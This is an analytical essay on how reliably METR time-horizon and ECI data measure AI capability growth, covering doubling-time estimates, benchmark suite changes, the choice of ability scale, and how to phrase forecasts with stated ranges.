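A point at the end of a trend line affects its slope more than a point in the middle, and on an ability scale the last point is usually the least certain. Four models on METR's January 2026 suite are an example: o3 (April 2025, 2.0 hours), GPT-5 (August 2025, 3.6 hours), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025, 5.3 hours) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026, 12 hours). The table gives the doubling time for three values within Opus 4.6's interval. The last column weights each model by the precision of its estimate, so Opus 4.6 counts a third as much as Opus 4.5 and a sixth as much as o3.

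| Assumed horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time, equal weights | Doubling time, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 6.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 hours | 4.0 months | 4.5 months |
| 66 hours | 2.2 months | 3.1 months |

With equal weights, the uncertainty about one model means the trend could be anywhere from slow to extremely fast. Weighting roughly halves that range. Leaving out Opus 4.6 gives an estimate of 5.2 months.

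Forecasters usually fit the trend line to models that set a record on release, and a model is more likely to set a record if its estimate happens to be too high. Weighting doesn't remove this selection bias, but comparing a model's horizons at two success rates can reveal an overestimate. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, points out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is almost on the existing straight line, although its 50% horizon jumped. This suggests that part of the jump came from noise or from the shape of the fitted curve.

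Tasks can also be scarce in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* notes that frontier models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Many of those were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which test skills that developers were already training for. Passing one or two more of the 14 tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

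### How a new suite can imitate an acceleration

Suppose horizons really double every four months, and an evaluator switches to a harder suite halfway through a year. If the new suite places every model one doubling too high, the evaluator will measure four doublings that year instead of three, and the doubling time will appear to be three months before returning to four the next year. If the new suite instead counts each real doubling as 1.25 doublings, the doubling time will appear to be 3.2 months for as long as the suite is in use.

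METR's first change of suite shows how hard it is to rule out such effects. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. After the January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for 2025 alone at about three months. The later figure includes models from the end of 2025, so the new suite may not explain the whole difference. But the 27% stretch from the old suite to the new one would by itself shorten 135 days to 106, and the 6% stretch among the five recent models would shorten it to 127.

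Lewis suspects a similar effect behind the acceleration that both METR's scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) show in 2024. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up when models reach them. At about the same time, the ECI gained many mathematics and coding benchmarks that separate models sharply. If Lewis is right, the agreement between the two scales is only weak evidence that progress accelerated, because the tests behind both scales changed just as the models did.

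Epoch AI found the acceleration on three metrics but not on WeirdML. That fits Lewis's explanation, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. Epoch AI's other explanation is that WeirdML gives models no external tools, and developers haven't focused on training models to work without them. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

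### How firm the doubling time is

ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so errors in the human times probably don't explain the trend. The one untested bias is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. This could make the scale one doubling too short between ten minutes and eight hours. That range would then contain 6.6 doublings instead of 5.6, so progress would be faster than the chart shows, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 3.1.

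The trend also holds when different curves are fitted to each model's results. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's logistic curve almost guarantees exponential growth. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves produce the same pattern, because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any overall curve and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The choice of curve therefore affects the estimated horizon of a single strong model much more than the trend over several years.

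None of these checks tests whether the trend holds for other kinds of work. Epoch AI's three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning (training on rewarded attempts) works well. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time of 3.6 months is good evidence about software tasks that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

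### Detecting a change of pace

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect a doubling in the speed of progress on an ability scale. They simulated models and benchmarks, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimated abilities, and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. This delay matters near the ceiling because ability estimates are noisiest there.

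The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated models did not accelerate, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. If 20 periods out of 100 contained a real acceleration and the method caught them all, it would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

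On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, when the annual gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, a ratio of 1.95 and just below the threshold of 2.

Anthropic's safety policy uses such a ratio to set a threshold for AI-driven progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed this threshold, based on METR's assessment of it. But Mowshowitz gives METR's interval for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the ratio alone doesn't establish that the rate has doubled. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

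### Growth curves that agree on the past

Even perfect measurements of past progress would not settle how fast AI ability will grow in the future. Moss compared four growth curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. They predict METR's results about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

In a simpler, invented example, three curves all rise from 25 minutes to 27 hours over two years. One doubles every four months throughout, one doubles faster as time goes on, and one doubles more slowly.

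| Time | Slowing | Constant | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 1 year | 4.8 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 2 years (last data) | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 3 years | 76 hours | 216 hours | 611 hours |
| 4 years | 108 hours | 1,728 hours | 27,648 hours |

Over the period the data cover, each bent curve stays within a factor of 1.4 of the constant-growth curve, which is less than the usual error for a single model. One year after the data end, the two bent curves differ by a factor of 8, and after two years they differ by a factor of 256. More precise measurement of past models would help to choose between the curves, but evidence about what could bend the trend may help more. Ho and colleagues mention that it could bend if growth in computing power slows or if AI systems speed up AI research.

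Their own forecast assumed a constant pace. They measured an annual gain of 0.55 units, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and projected an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028. They then converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, using

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

The conversion is the weakest part of the forecast. It was fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so forecasting a 17-week horizon extends it by more than eight doublings. If the factor of 3.69 were 10% too high over that range, the forecast horizon would be about twice as long as it should be.

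Ho and colleagues also checked how a forecast made in September 2024 would have performed. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, just before reasoning models appeared. The forecast would have been slightly too low, because every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

Their estimate of the annual gain has since proved too low again. It converts to between 13 and 16 ECI points a year. At that rate, the frontier would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to between 167 and 170 in November 2026. The actual record was 174, roughly three to seven months ahead of that projection, though Epoch AI's change of method that month may account for part of the difference.

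### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best measured model had a horizon of about five hours at the time of the forecast, and extending the long-run trend to the end of the year gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

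Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The reasons included both the uncertain 12-hour estimate and the model's results on long tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably.

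METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March guess. One measurement near the ceiling had led an expert to raise a forecast more than fourfold, equivalent to over seven months of progress at the current pace, and the November results don't support so large a change. They also don't show that the January method was right, because the 27 hours come from new tasks whose human times are uncertain.

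The figures also don't fit a single trend line. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about 75 hours by late November if we start from 12 hours in February, but about 53 if we start from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours the previous November. Either the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that took humans as long would have been, or public models have improved more slowly this year than the fitted trend.

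Forecasts can also be too high. ryan_greenblatt thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August 2025 if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did scale it up, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes.

### Whether equal steps are equal progress

Lewis's objection to ability scales applies even when every measurement is accurate. If no scale has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, a straight trend line may reflect the choice of scale. Lewis notes that the ECI shows fairly steady gains while time horizons grow exponentially, although both describe much the same models. If hours were taken literally as a unit of progress, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

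In the invented data below, scores on scale A rise by one unit every six months. Scales B and C give the same models different numbers but rank them in the same order.

| Month | Scale A | Scale B (A²/4) | Scale C (2√A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Progress is steady on scale A. On scale B, the last step is seven times as large as the first, and on scale C it is about a quarter as large. If dramatic acceleration is defined as a doubling of speed, it occurs on B but not on A or C. The test results can't identify the right scale, because changing the ability scale and adjusting each item's curve to match leaves every predicted pass rate unchanged.

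The choice of scale affects any forecast made by extending a straight line. For an item with a difficulty of 8 and a slope of 1 on scale A, continuing the last step on each scale to month 48 and converting back to A gives a pass rate of 50% from scale A, 20% from scale B and 81% from scale C.

Log-odds would give the unit an exact meaning if every item had the same slope, but real items have different slopes, so the factor by which one unit multiplies the odds of a pass varies from item to item. Lewis adds that a meaningful unit for answering mathematics questions is still not a unit of mathematical ability.

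Human working time arguably means more outside the benchmark, since employers pay for hours. But doubling the time a task takes people doesn't necessarily make it harder for AI by the same amount each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Lewis argues that the exponential trend in time horizons may also reflect how people work, because the time a person needs grows very quickly as a task gets harder for them. On that view, time horizons could grow exponentially while AI ability grows steadily.

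Forecasters can reply most usefully by converting the result back into pass rates on named tasks. A forecast that a model will pass half of a certain benchmark by a certain date means the same thing on every scale, and anyone can check it. The conversion doesn't justify the straight line behind the forecast, as the three pass rates show.

### What a horizon beyond every task would mean

The relation between human time and difficulty may change for very long tasks. Cotra points out that people can rarely split an hour of debugging among several workers, but they routinely divide a month-long project into parts. Few year-long projects seem to be single tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is.

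Suppose a 480-hour project consists of twelve 40-hour parts, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each part. If it gets one attempt at each part and can't detect its failures, it completes the project 28% of the time. If it can check each part reliably and try up to three times, it completes the project 99% of the time. A 480-hour horizon would therefore depend on how well a project divides and how easily the model can check the parts, as well as on the model's ability. Cotra expects dividing projects to work only partly, because workers who understand the whole project make better decisions about its parts. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need.

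How far a trend can be projected depends on the kind of work as much as on its length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI values with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, those gaps correspond to 18 and 19 months of progress. The true delay would be longer if OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the extrapolated one, as Naam also reports.

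Changing the definition of success can have an even larger effect. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI with people's success rate at each task length, instead of a fixed 50%. The resulting horizon, more than 800,000 years, doesn't correspond to any real task. But because the curve is steep, using a stronger human comparison group moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. The dates are more stable than the horizons, but they depend entirely on the curve.

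### How far to project and how to state it

In the example with three growth curves, the slowing and accelerating curves differ by a factor of 2.4 six months after the last data, about as much as the possible error in human times. Six months is a quarter of that example's two-year record. A single central forecast therefore seems reasonable for up to about a quarter of the length of the reliable record, or one to two doublings past the hardest task that some models pass and others fail, whichever comes first.

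Beyond that, a forecaster should give a separate date for each plausible growth curve. More than about four doublings out, the curves differ so much that a date mainly reflects the forecaster's view of what causes progress, and the forecaster should state that view.

A forecast made in late November 2026 could read like this:

If the longest public time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 100 hours around June 2027, or around the end of 2027 if doubling slows to every seven months. An error in the human times could move the date for 100 hours of real work by four months either way in the first case and eight in the second. The forecast covers software tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate.

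A projection should also include a prediction for a named test under stated conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. If that benchmark has a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, a model would need to be about 17 points above Astra to solve half the original set, which would take 15 months at 14 points a year. With a slope of 0.1, it would take 30 months. The slope is a guess until more models solve some of the problems, and with only two successes, Astra's pass rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 10%. A responsible forecast would therefore give a range of at least one to three years.

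Finally, the forecast should specify when new results could test it. From a measured time horizon of 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts 86 hours after six months, and a doubling time of seven months predicts 49. METR's usual error of a factor of two could hide that difference. After a year, the predictions are 272 and 89 hours. Results from one well-measured model could then favour one doubling time over the other, provided that the suite by then contains tasks long enough for the model to fail.
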